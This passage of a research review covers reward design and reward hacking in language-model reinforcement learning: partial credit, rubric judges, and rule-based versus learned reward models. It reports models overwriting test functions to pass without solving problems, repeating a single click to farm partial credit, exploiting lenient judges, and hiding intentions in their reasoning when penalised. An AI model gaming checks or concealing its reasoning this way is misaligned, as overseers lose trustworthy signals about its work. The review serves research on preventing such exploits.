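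According to Yang and colleagues, Bowen Baker and colleagues found evidence that heavy penalties for undesirable written reasoning lead a model to hide its intentions behind harmless-looking text. Light pressure on that reasoning may improve the model's performance.

### Partial credit for language models

Language models usually receive their reward when an answer is complete. Partial credit given at that point is not potential-based, because no later step subtracts it, so it can change which of two imperfect models ranks higher.

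Suppose one model solves 30% of programming problems and passes no tests on the rest, while another passes 60% of the tests on every problem but never solves one. Rewarding only complete solutions gives them average scores of 0.3 and 0, while rewarding the share of tests passed gives them 0.3 and 0.6. If the designer needs working programs, partial credit favours the wrong model. A model that solved every problem would score highest under both rewards, but training with partial credit could stall before that point and produce a model like the second.

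If a reward scores each step of a model's reasoning and adds up the scores, the model can raise its total by adding trivial steps, much as the agent on the line farmed its bonus. Four steps scoring 0.8 each earn 3.2, and five trivial extra steps scoring 0.9 each raise the total to 7.7. Yang and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues identified summing step scores as a main cause of hacking with step-by-step rewards. Valuing a solution by its lowest remaining step score substantially reduced the problem. In the example, the extra steps would then gain nothing, because the lowest score is 0.8 with or without them.

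Yang and colleagues add that step rewards can teach a model to imitate the style of careful reasoning, for example by inserting transition words, without doing the reasoning. Several experiments have compared sparse and dense rewards on the same task, with mixed results.

#### A web agent that kept clicking the same button

In *WorkForceAgent-R1*, Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report the clearest result against partial credit. They trained language models to do office tasks on web pages, such as filling in forms and sorting lists. At each step the model wrote its reasoning and then an action, and the reward function compared that action with a reference answer.

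The study tested three rewards. The sparse reward gave 1 point for the right type of action with the right details. The fully dense reward gave continuous partial credit for how closely the action's text resembled the reference. The mixed reward required an exact match for the type of action and gave partial credit for its details.

With the fully dense reward, the average score quickly rose to about 0.6 and then fluctuated, while response length fell almost to zero. The model had learned to repeat the most common action in its prompts, a click on an element labelled a324, whatever the task required. With the mixed reward, it kept producing actions endlessly after its answer should have ended. The sparse reward gave steadier training and better performance.

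The first exploit was possible because the partial credit measured how closely a command's text resembled the right answer, not how much progress it made on the task. The command click('a324') has 13 characters, and 9 of them are the same in a click on any other element with a four-character label. A click on the wrong button therefore looks about two thirds correct, even though it may achieve nothing.

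The experiment supports exact rewards more strongly than it supports short ones. The sparse reward had three components. Besides awarding the main point, it gave 0.1 for the correct format and 0.1 for the right type of action with the wrong details, and it subtracted 0.9 if the model wrote anything after its action. The penalty targets the behaviour that appeared under the mixed reward. Zhuang and colleagues warn that their reward may still encourage superficial hacking.

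#### Choosing database columns

*ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller difference in a system that turns questions into database queries. One language model first chooses the relevant columns of the database, then writes a query that uses them. During training, the target for the column choice is the set of columns that the model's own correct queries have used most often.

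The sparse reward for choosing columns required an exact match with that target. The dense reward gave credit for covering any set of columns that had led to a correct query, and subtracted up to half a point for columns that no correct query had used. The researchers measured the quality of the chosen columns by passing them to a separate model and checking how often it wrote correct queries.

| Training | Correct with chosen columns | Correct, whole system |
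|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Dense reward for columns | 62.3% | 62.1% |
| Sparse reward for columns | 64.2% | 65.3% |

The sparse reward improved the choice of columns by 2.7 points. The dense reward improved it by 0.8 points but made the whole system 1.5 points worse.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been reward hacking, with the model settling for selections that looked reasonable but were incomplete. The formula can also reward selecting too many columns. Suppose one correct query used columns A and B, and another used A, C and D. A model that selects all four covers both sets and includes no column that neither query used, so it gets full marks without deciding which columns it needs. Chen and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

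They also offer an explanation that involves no exploit. The two stages share one model, and for much of training the dense reward for the first stage produced updates about twice as large as those from the sparse query reward for the second. This imbalance may have disrupted the model's ability to write queries. If so, partial credit did harm by dominating training, much as a term with highly variable scores can dominate another term given the same weight.

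Even the sparse reward in this system included an extra term, a penalty of up to half a point for long answers. The penalty applied only to correct answers, so the model could not gain by giving short wrong ones. The average output fell from 1,900 to 930 tokens during reinforcement learning, while accuracy rose.

#### Putting paragraphs back in order

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* that partial credit did at least as well as a sparse reward. They removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents, shuffled them, and trained language models to put each one back in its place. The sparse reward gave 1 point for a perfect order and nothing otherwise. The partial-credit reward gave credit for the share of paragraphs in the right place, as long as the answer used every paragraph exactly once.

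They then tested the models on RULER, a benchmark for handling long texts. The two rewards led to similar scores for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but the sparse reward led to clearly worse scores for a Qwen model with 7 billion. Xiao and colleagues suspect that training became unstable because the model earned a reward so rarely.

That is plausible because eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a model that guesses would almost never earn the sparse reward. A random order puts one paragraph in the right place on average, which earns an eighth of a point under the dense reward. The dense reward therefore gives the model some guidance long before it can solve the whole puzzle.

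Partial credit here rewards a correct part of the answer, a paragraph in the right place, whereas the web agent's rewarded clicks on the wrong button that only resembled a correct step. The rule that every paragraph be used once also stops a model from guaranteeing one match by naming the same paragraph in all eight places. But Xiao and colleagues measured benchmark scores rather than exploits, so their result shows that a model can learn less from a sparse reward but doesn't show that such a reward is easier to hack.

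#### A loophole that pays the same under both rewards

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) counted exploits directly in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The instructions named the function that would test the model's program. If the model wrote its own function with that name, that function replaced the real tests, and the model could pass without solving the problem.

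The sparse reward gave 3 points for passing every test and nothing for passing only some. The dense reward gave 3 points multiplied by the share of tests passed. Both added half a point for code that compiled. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times with the training problems in different orders.

Hacking took over slightly later under the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and by the end of training the amount of hacking was almost the same under both rewards. The model discovered its first hack no later under the dense reward, but hacking then spread more slowly. Honest answers that passed some of the tests raised the group average that GRPO uses for comparison, so a hack's reward exceeded that average by less.

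Neither reward could have closed this loophole, because a model that replaces the tests earns every point however the designer divides them up. The result counts against the idea that a sparse reward is safer because it offers fewer ways to earn points, since the model needed only one way to earn them all. It also gives little support to the opposite belief, that detailed rewards leave a model less room to hack, which Wong and colleagues describe as common.

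Partial credit did cause a separate problem in two training runs. The model's answers suddenly grew until they all hit the length limit, and it stopped producing useful programs. One of these runs used a version of the task without the loophole, so the loophole was not necessary for the failure. Wong and colleagues think that on some hard problems, partly correct answers came out worse in the comparison than long, useless ones, and that training then reinforced the useless ones. They saw no such collapse with the sparse reward unless they also trained the model against a monitor for hacking.

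### Shorter rewards for walking robots

Robotics also offers a case for fewer terms. Rewards for training humanoid robots to walk often have 20 or more terms, including detailed rules about posture, joint positions and where the feet should land. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer than ten and added a term only when they needed it.

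Their reward function mainly rewards the robot for moving and turning at the speeds it is told to. Other terms guide the height of its feet, keep its torso upright, and discourage extreme poses, crossed feet and jerky movements. The robot also gets a small reward for every time step on which it has not fallen. After 15 minutes of training in simulation on a single graphics card, two models of humanoid robot trained with this reward had learned to walk on rough ground and recover from pushes.

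Seo and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the reward short. A designer can tune a few weights much faster than twenty, which matters when each test on a real robot may lead to another round of training. A short reward also leaves the robot free to find its own way of moving. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about the Go program AlphaGo. They argue that it could make its famous unexpected move because it was not rewarded for playing in a particular way.

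Neither reason concerns exploits, and Seo and colleagues did not measure any. They did not train the same robots on a conventional 20-term reward to see which reward produced more unwanted behaviour. Their results show that many of the usual terms are unnecessary for good walking, which removes one argument for including them.

Some of the guidance also moved from the reward to other parts of the training. The simulation ended a run whenever anything but the robot's feet touched the ground. It pushed the robot at random, varied the terrain and friction, and gradually increased the penalties as the robot learned to stay up longer. A reward can be short partly because the environment rules out behaviour that the designer would otherwise have to penalise.

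The short reward includes a bonus that the robot earns at every step it stays upright. This kind of bonus can cause trouble in the grid puzzles. If a puzzle ends on success, the bonus gives the agent a reason not to finish. The walking task has no such end point, and the designers want the robot to stay upright for as long as possible, so the bonus rewards the behavior they want.

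## How checklists of many criteria are exploited

Tests can check whether a program works, but no simple test can check whether medical advice is correct, complete, relevant and safe. Developers of language models often reward such answers using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another language model, the judge, checks one by one. A rubric for a single question may have thirty criteria, but each is a plain sentence that anyone can read, so the reward is easy to inspect despite its length.

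### How verdicts become a reward

A person, or often a language model, first writes a rubric for each question in the training set. During training, the judge gives a yes or no on each criterion for every answer written by the model being trained. An aggregation rule then combines these verdicts into one number, the reward.

The most common way to combine the criteria is a weighted sum. An answer earns a positive weight by containing what the criterion describes. Negative weights are for faults the answer should avoid. In the version used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), an answer that avoids such a fault earns the absolute value of that weight. Dividing the answer's total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights gives a reward between 0 and 1.

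The table applies this rule to two answers to a parent whose baby has a fever. The rubric is an illustration and does not come from a real training set.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to seek urgent care if the baby is under three months old | 3 | Yes | No |
| Advises plenty of fluids | 1 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 1 | No | Yes |
| Suggests light clothing | 1 | No | Yes |
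| Offers to answer further questions | 1 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −2 | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Answer B leaves out the most important advice but scores higher than answer A, because four easy criteria together outweigh the hard one. The list also doesn't cover length or whether the rest of the answer is true, so answer B could run to ten pages and contain several false statements without losing a point. The judge can also make mistakes. If answer B said that young babies can become ill quickly, a lenient judge might count this as advice to seek urgent care and give answer B full marks.

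### Credit for things the answer does not contain

To isolate the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and changed the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and scientific questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive to run. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

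Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. They calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

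With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

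Before training, only about 10% of the weak judge's verdicts on the model's medical answers were passes that most of the panel rejected. Training then rewarded the kinds of answer that led to these passes, so such passes became more common among the new credits.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge made. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge credited it although the answer met only some of them. For instance, a judge might credit "advises stopping the drug and calling a doctor" when the answer only advises calling a doctor. In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as stated, perhaps by inferring a claim from context or overlooking a missing reason. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, accepting a related concept or an answer that was only on the right topic.

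GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. This consistency limits how much protection a long list of criteria can give. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests combining several rewards, which works best when their errors are independent. In a rubric, one judge checks every criterion, so an answer that exploits its leniency can collect credit on many criteria at once.

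The wording of a criterion can also make it easier to exploit. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe models that repeat a rubric's keywords without doing the work, for example by stating that they have ensured safety. They also report evidence that small judge models may need more precise criteria than large ones.

The judge's most common mistake is to pass a criterion with several parts when the response satisfies only one of them. Splitting the parts into separate criteria should prevent this, which makes the rubric longer and, in this respect, harder to exploit. But if the score is a weighted sum, the model can then earn credit for the easy part alone.

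A developer without a panel may still be able to tell when training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training reward was still rising near the end, so it did not show that training had stopped helping.

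### What a long list still omits

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly cannot deduct points for faults the rubric does not mention. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

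The panel also rated the answers on seven-point scales. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. A better judge reduced the harm but did not remove it. In medicine, overall quality fell roughly twice as much with the weak judge as with the better one.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 questions, about 26 per question, and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% depended on whether a claim was true or whether the answer avoided a fault. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that rewarded including something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those about truth or avoiding faults. Its answers became longer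 and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention, but cannot easily list every way it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Rubrics therefore leave out conciseness, which conflicts directly with the criteria they include because every extra fact makes the answer longer. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and they trained only one model for each combination of settings. Their comparison without a rubric also relies on language models' judgments of quality, and those models could share a bias towards particular kinds of answer.

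One remedy is to add criteria for common faults. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports an early test in which including these "pitfall" criteria made minimal difference to scores on a medical benchmark, as did weighting the criteria. A language model wrote the pitfall criteria, which may have been too generic to catch the faults that occurred.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for the faults before training starts. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. A second model, the quality judge, must confirm that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewing model finds that the revision has kept the valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

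In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital's name, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the geography. In another example, the original criterion requires a definition of a technical term without saying what a correct definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time. RubricArmor's repairs raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The repairs helped less when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing bad answers. Accuracy was then 71.7%, and on one test set it fell below that of the original rubrics, perhaps because some repairs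 penalised good answers for unconfirmed defects.

Training with the repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a competing method had a higher raw win rate on one benchmark, 40.0% against 39.6%, but RubricArmor led 33.6% to 31.9% when the benchmark corrected for length. This suggests that the model trained with RubricArmor relied less on long answers, though the evidence about exploitation is indirect. The researchers did not count exploits during training, and a policy that trains for thousands of steps may find defects that the attacking model missed.

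### When easy criteria make up for hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage to the weighted sum itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medical rubrics and scored its answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote to judge whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user.

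Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

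The size of the fall depends on which model grades the responses. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced these scores, and it agreed with physicians slightly less than the average physician did. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points instead of 28.1. Some of that difference is probably the leniency that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. But leniency towards the trained model cannot explain why its scores fell even with this judge.

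The researchers saw the incentive before training anything, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how much the reward changed on a 100-point scale. The middle column shows results for the same criteria in groups, where a group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also rewrites each group.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing groups | ProRubric |
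|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a model would probably score higher if it dropped the key advice and named one extra item. Grouping removes the gain from naming items. Dropping the key advice still lowers the score only slightly under any of the rules, perhaps because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the group containing that advice, so they had no credit in that group to lose.

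#### What each rule rewards the model for improving

Suppose a group of three equally weighted criteria is worth 1 point in total, and the model currently meets them with probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The first might be a correct decision about urgent care, and the other two might be reminders about fluids and clothing.

If the reward is a sum, each criterion is worth a third of a point, and the expected reward is (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.7. Raising any of the three probabilities by 0.1 adds about 0.033, so the model gains as much from perfecting a reminder as from improving the urgent decision by the same amount. The reminder is usually easier to improve.

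Under an all-or-nothing rule, the model earns the point only if all three criteria hold. If they succeed or fail independently, the expected reward is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243. The rate at which this grows with one criterion's probability is the product of the other two probabilities:

- for the hard criterion, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- for either easy criterion, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

An improvement of 0.1 in the hard criterion now adds 0.081 to the reward, three times as much as the same improvement in an easy one. The model no longer gets any reward for meeting only the easy criteria.

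The disadvantage is the same as with other sparse rewards. If the model met the hard criterion only 1% of the time, it would earn the point on fewer than 1% of its answers. About 94% of the time, eight answers to the same question would then all get the same score on this group of criteria, which would give GRPO no difference to train on. Adding up the criteria would at least distinguish answers with the reminders from answers without them.

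ProRubric limits this problem by using two to five groups of criteria per question. In an emergency consultation, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous conditions, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A language model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, and adds that an answer fails the group if it makes a serious error, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that the answer passes.

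#### Keeping the criteria and changing the rule

The researchers changed one part of the training at a time to find out whether the sum was responsible. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
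| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the fall. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, while removing or penalising some unhelpful ones, did not help either. The two answers about a fever show how this can happen, because four easy criteria together still outweigh one with triple weight.

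Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Scoring the whole list at once recovered 10.7. In that version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, so no criterion is worth a fixed number of points.

These changes affect the judge's task as well as the arithmetic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arithmetic. A judge that gives one overall score can mark an answer down for being long or confusing even if no criterion mentions it, so some of the improvement may come from filling gaps in the list. With an all-or-nothing group, the judge must also confirm several requirements in one verdict, the kind of task that led to the most common mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

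All-or-nothing credit was not essential. A version of ProRubric that gave each group one of four grades reached an appropriateness of 36.3, about the same as the all-or-nothing version. In these successful versions, the model cannot earn a fixed amount for each criterion separately.

All of them still ended well below the untrained model. ProRubric adds its groups' scores together, so a model can still earn more by adding material to satisfy another group. Its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Without a rubric, one judge mostly preferred ProRubric's answers and another mostly preferred the untrained model's.

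#### How much is the sum and how much the omissions

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to the sum. In another experiment in the later paper that bears on this dispute, the researchers added a single criterion to every rubric. It required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

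| | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion improved appropriateness by 8.2 points under the weighted sum, and ProRubric improved it by 10.8 points without the criterion. Using both improved it by 17.1 points, nearly the sum of the separate gains. Missing criteria and the aggregation rule therefore both seem to matter, and fixing one leaves most of the damage from the other.

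The new criterion had an advantage because it asked for almost exactly what the physicians' criteria measure. It carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. The judge applied it unreliably. The researchers had a stronger judge review a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed this criterion, and it found that 52% of the failures were unwarranted.

Weaker optimisation pressure also helped. With a strong penalty for departing from the untrained model, the weighted sum scored 49.3 on appropriateness but only 28.4 on coverage, so the model had learned little. ProRubric with a milder penalty achieved a better combination, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage.

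The researchers also trained a model to imitate existing answers, each of which had the highest rubric score among six samples, and the model's appropriateness rose to 66.3. Choosing the best of six answers puts far less pressure on a rubric than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, and here it did no visible harm. But the answers may already have been better than Qwen3-4B's own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pressure.

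#### Gates and uneven scores

A designer can also protect particular criteria from being outweighed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the rubric marks some criteria as essential. The reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly satisfies two or more of them. If urgent care were the essential criterion in the fever example, answer B's reward would fall from 0.67 to 0 and answer A would keep its 0.56. This protection depends on marking the right criteria as essential.

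Criteria with equal weights may still have unequal influence. Some judges give each criterion a continuous score for how confident they are that the answer meets it, instead of yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score for answers that meet it and for answers that do not. Suppose three criteria have the same weight, but one has a gain of 20 and the other two have gains of 5. An answer that meets only the first will typically score higher than an answer that meets only the other two.

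Equalising the gains made the rankings worse. With one judge, the original scores put 75.3% of groups of answers in entirely the right order. This fell to 70.3% when the researchers used the true labels to equalise the gains, because dividing by a small gain magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores. Limiting extreme scores worked better because it stopped one very confident verdict from dominating while keeping the information in moderate ones.

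Fan and colleagues treat the answer that meets more criteria as the better one. By that standard, answer B about the fever is better than answer A. Their correction can make the count of criteria met more accurate, but it does not stop a model from meeting several trivial criteria instead of one important one.

### Scoring a random part of the list

Rubrics for different questions often repeat generic criteria such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized". A model that learns an easy way to satisfy one of these, such as opening with a tidy list, can use it in every answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make such habits earn reward less reliably by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Within a step, they score all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair.

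Randomly dropping criteria during training changes how steady an answer's advantage is, but not which answers have the advantage on average. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 4 points because of a single criterion with weight 4, and another leads by 4 points because of four criteria with weight 1 each. If training drops each criterion half the time, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always either 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. The model should therefore learn narrow tricks more slowly than broad improvements, although the researchers offer this as intuition, not an established explanation.

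Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from other datasets. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

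| Model size | Medicine: none dropped | About 30% | About 50% | Science: none dropped | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the decline after the peak but did not prevent it, and it hardly changed the peak itself. On the science questions, the largest model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The gains were largest on criteria about substance, such as comparisons and limitations. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

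In medicine, dropping between 20% and 50% of the criteria gave results at least as good as those of the full rubric, but dropping 60% lowered the score by half a point. The researchers had expected scores to fall once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and training drops each independently with probability one half, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout drops the three together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It improved the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

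The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which the model's answers differ most, led to a medical score of 27.0, lower than the 28.2 achieved with the unchanged rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this weighting may concentrate training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

### Whether a longer list is easier to exploit

These studies offer arguments for both short and long checklists. If the criteria have equal weights, an answer that misses one of five loses a fifth of the reward, while an answer that misses one of thirty loses about 3%. A longer list also has more easy criteria that can make up the loss. But a shorter list leaves out more, so an answer can fail in ways that none of the list's criteria cover.

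In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric length varied between subjects but did not predict the damage from training on a weighted sum.

| Subject | Criteria per question | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 27–32 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | 27–32 | −7.1 |
| Writing | 27–32 | +16.0 |
| Science | 7.5 | −11.2 |

The kind of criterion seems to matter more. In medicine, a model could raise its score by naming things without discussing them. In science, criteria often required a derivation, and naming an item earned nothing. Science answers still became less appropriate, because the model could score higher by adding correct but unrequested material. The subjects also differ in their tasks, and the researchers say four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the criteria. They could not explain why writing improved.

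RubricArmor shows that a rubric can improve substantially without getting much longer. On one set of test questions, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, while accuracy in choosing the better answer rose from 62.1% to 73.6%. The original rubrics had fewer than five criteria each, yet the attacking model could still find bad answers that met all of them. Rubric Dropout shortens the list that applies at each step, but the model still has to satisfy the full list over the whole run, so the method's success is not evidence for writing shorter rubrics.

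Some researchers have varied the number of criteria more directly, but they measured performance, not exploitation. In *RubricRL* (2025), results for text-to-image models improved steadily as the number of criteria per prompt rose from 4 to 10, especially for counting and positioning objects. The researchers stress that this depends on an accurate judge. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mei, Gu and colleagues gather evidence from searches before writing criteria, and they cap the size of each rubric because very large ones can add redundancy and noise. They too evaluate their rubrics by benchmark scores.

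No study that measured exploitation varied only the number of criteria. That would be hard to do, because removing a criterion also removes something the designer cares about, and merging two criteria keeps their content but makes the judge's decision harder. The closest experiment merged all of ProRubric's groups into one, so the judge gave a single verdict on the whole list. Appropriateness barely changed, at 36.9 against 36.8, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. In about two thirds of cases, all the answers to a question earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from them.

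## Whether fixed rules are safer than learned reward models

A language model has to judge every answer scored with a rubric, but some tasks don't need a judge. A short program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer, or run tests on code. Researchers call rewards computed this way rule-based or verifiable.

For most other tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, developers use a learned reward model, usually trained on comparisons between pairs of answers. A third option, between fixed rules and learned reward models, is to have a language model judge whether an answer matches the known correct one.

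*What Broke & Why* recommends rule-based rewards wherever a task allows them. A program that applies fixed rules always gives the same output the same score and uses very little compute, and developers can work out what it trains the model to do. A learned reward model only approximates the judgments it was trained on, so the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors.

### What each kind gets wrong

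A fixed check is usually exact but covers very little. A program that compares final answers doesn't check the reasoning, and one that runs three tests doesn't check any inputs outside those tests. A wrong solution that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces both.

Suppose a model answers correctly 50% of the time and gives wrong answers that pass the check 5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.55. If training moves it to 40% correct answers and 55% wrong answers that pass, the reward rises to 0.95 while correctness falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when an imperfect check causes this and reproduces it in a language model. A correction based on auditing the check's verdicts reversed the trend.

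A learned reward model can respond to almost anything in an answer, including its tone and content, but it is trained on only a limited sample of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. A policy can then write answers far longer than any in those comparisons, where the pattern no longer holds. The more training changes the policy, the less its answers resemble those used to train the reward model.

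### Why DeepSeek used rules for reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek made an influential argument for fixed checks in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes how it trained its reasoning models. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic. The reward had two equally weighted terms, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

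The developers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy would also have needed a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and neither term in its short reward discouraged this. For the next model, R1, the developers added a term that rewarded a higher share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this term kept the language consistent but slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark.

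R1 also had to handle general requests, which no program could check. The developers trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety on 106,000 labelled examples. They used these models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. That stage, which also included rule-based rewards, raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, from 62.1 to 87.6.

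*DeepSeek-R1* includes one training curve as evidence of hacking. The reward from the helpfulness model rises while the language model gets worse at programming contests. But the helpfulness model was trained only on questions that did not require reasoning, so the decline may be due as much to what the reward left out as to errors in the reward model. The paper doesn't include a run that rewards mathematics with a neural reward model, so it cannot show how fixed rules and learned reward models compare on the same task.

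### Training on the same task with both kinds

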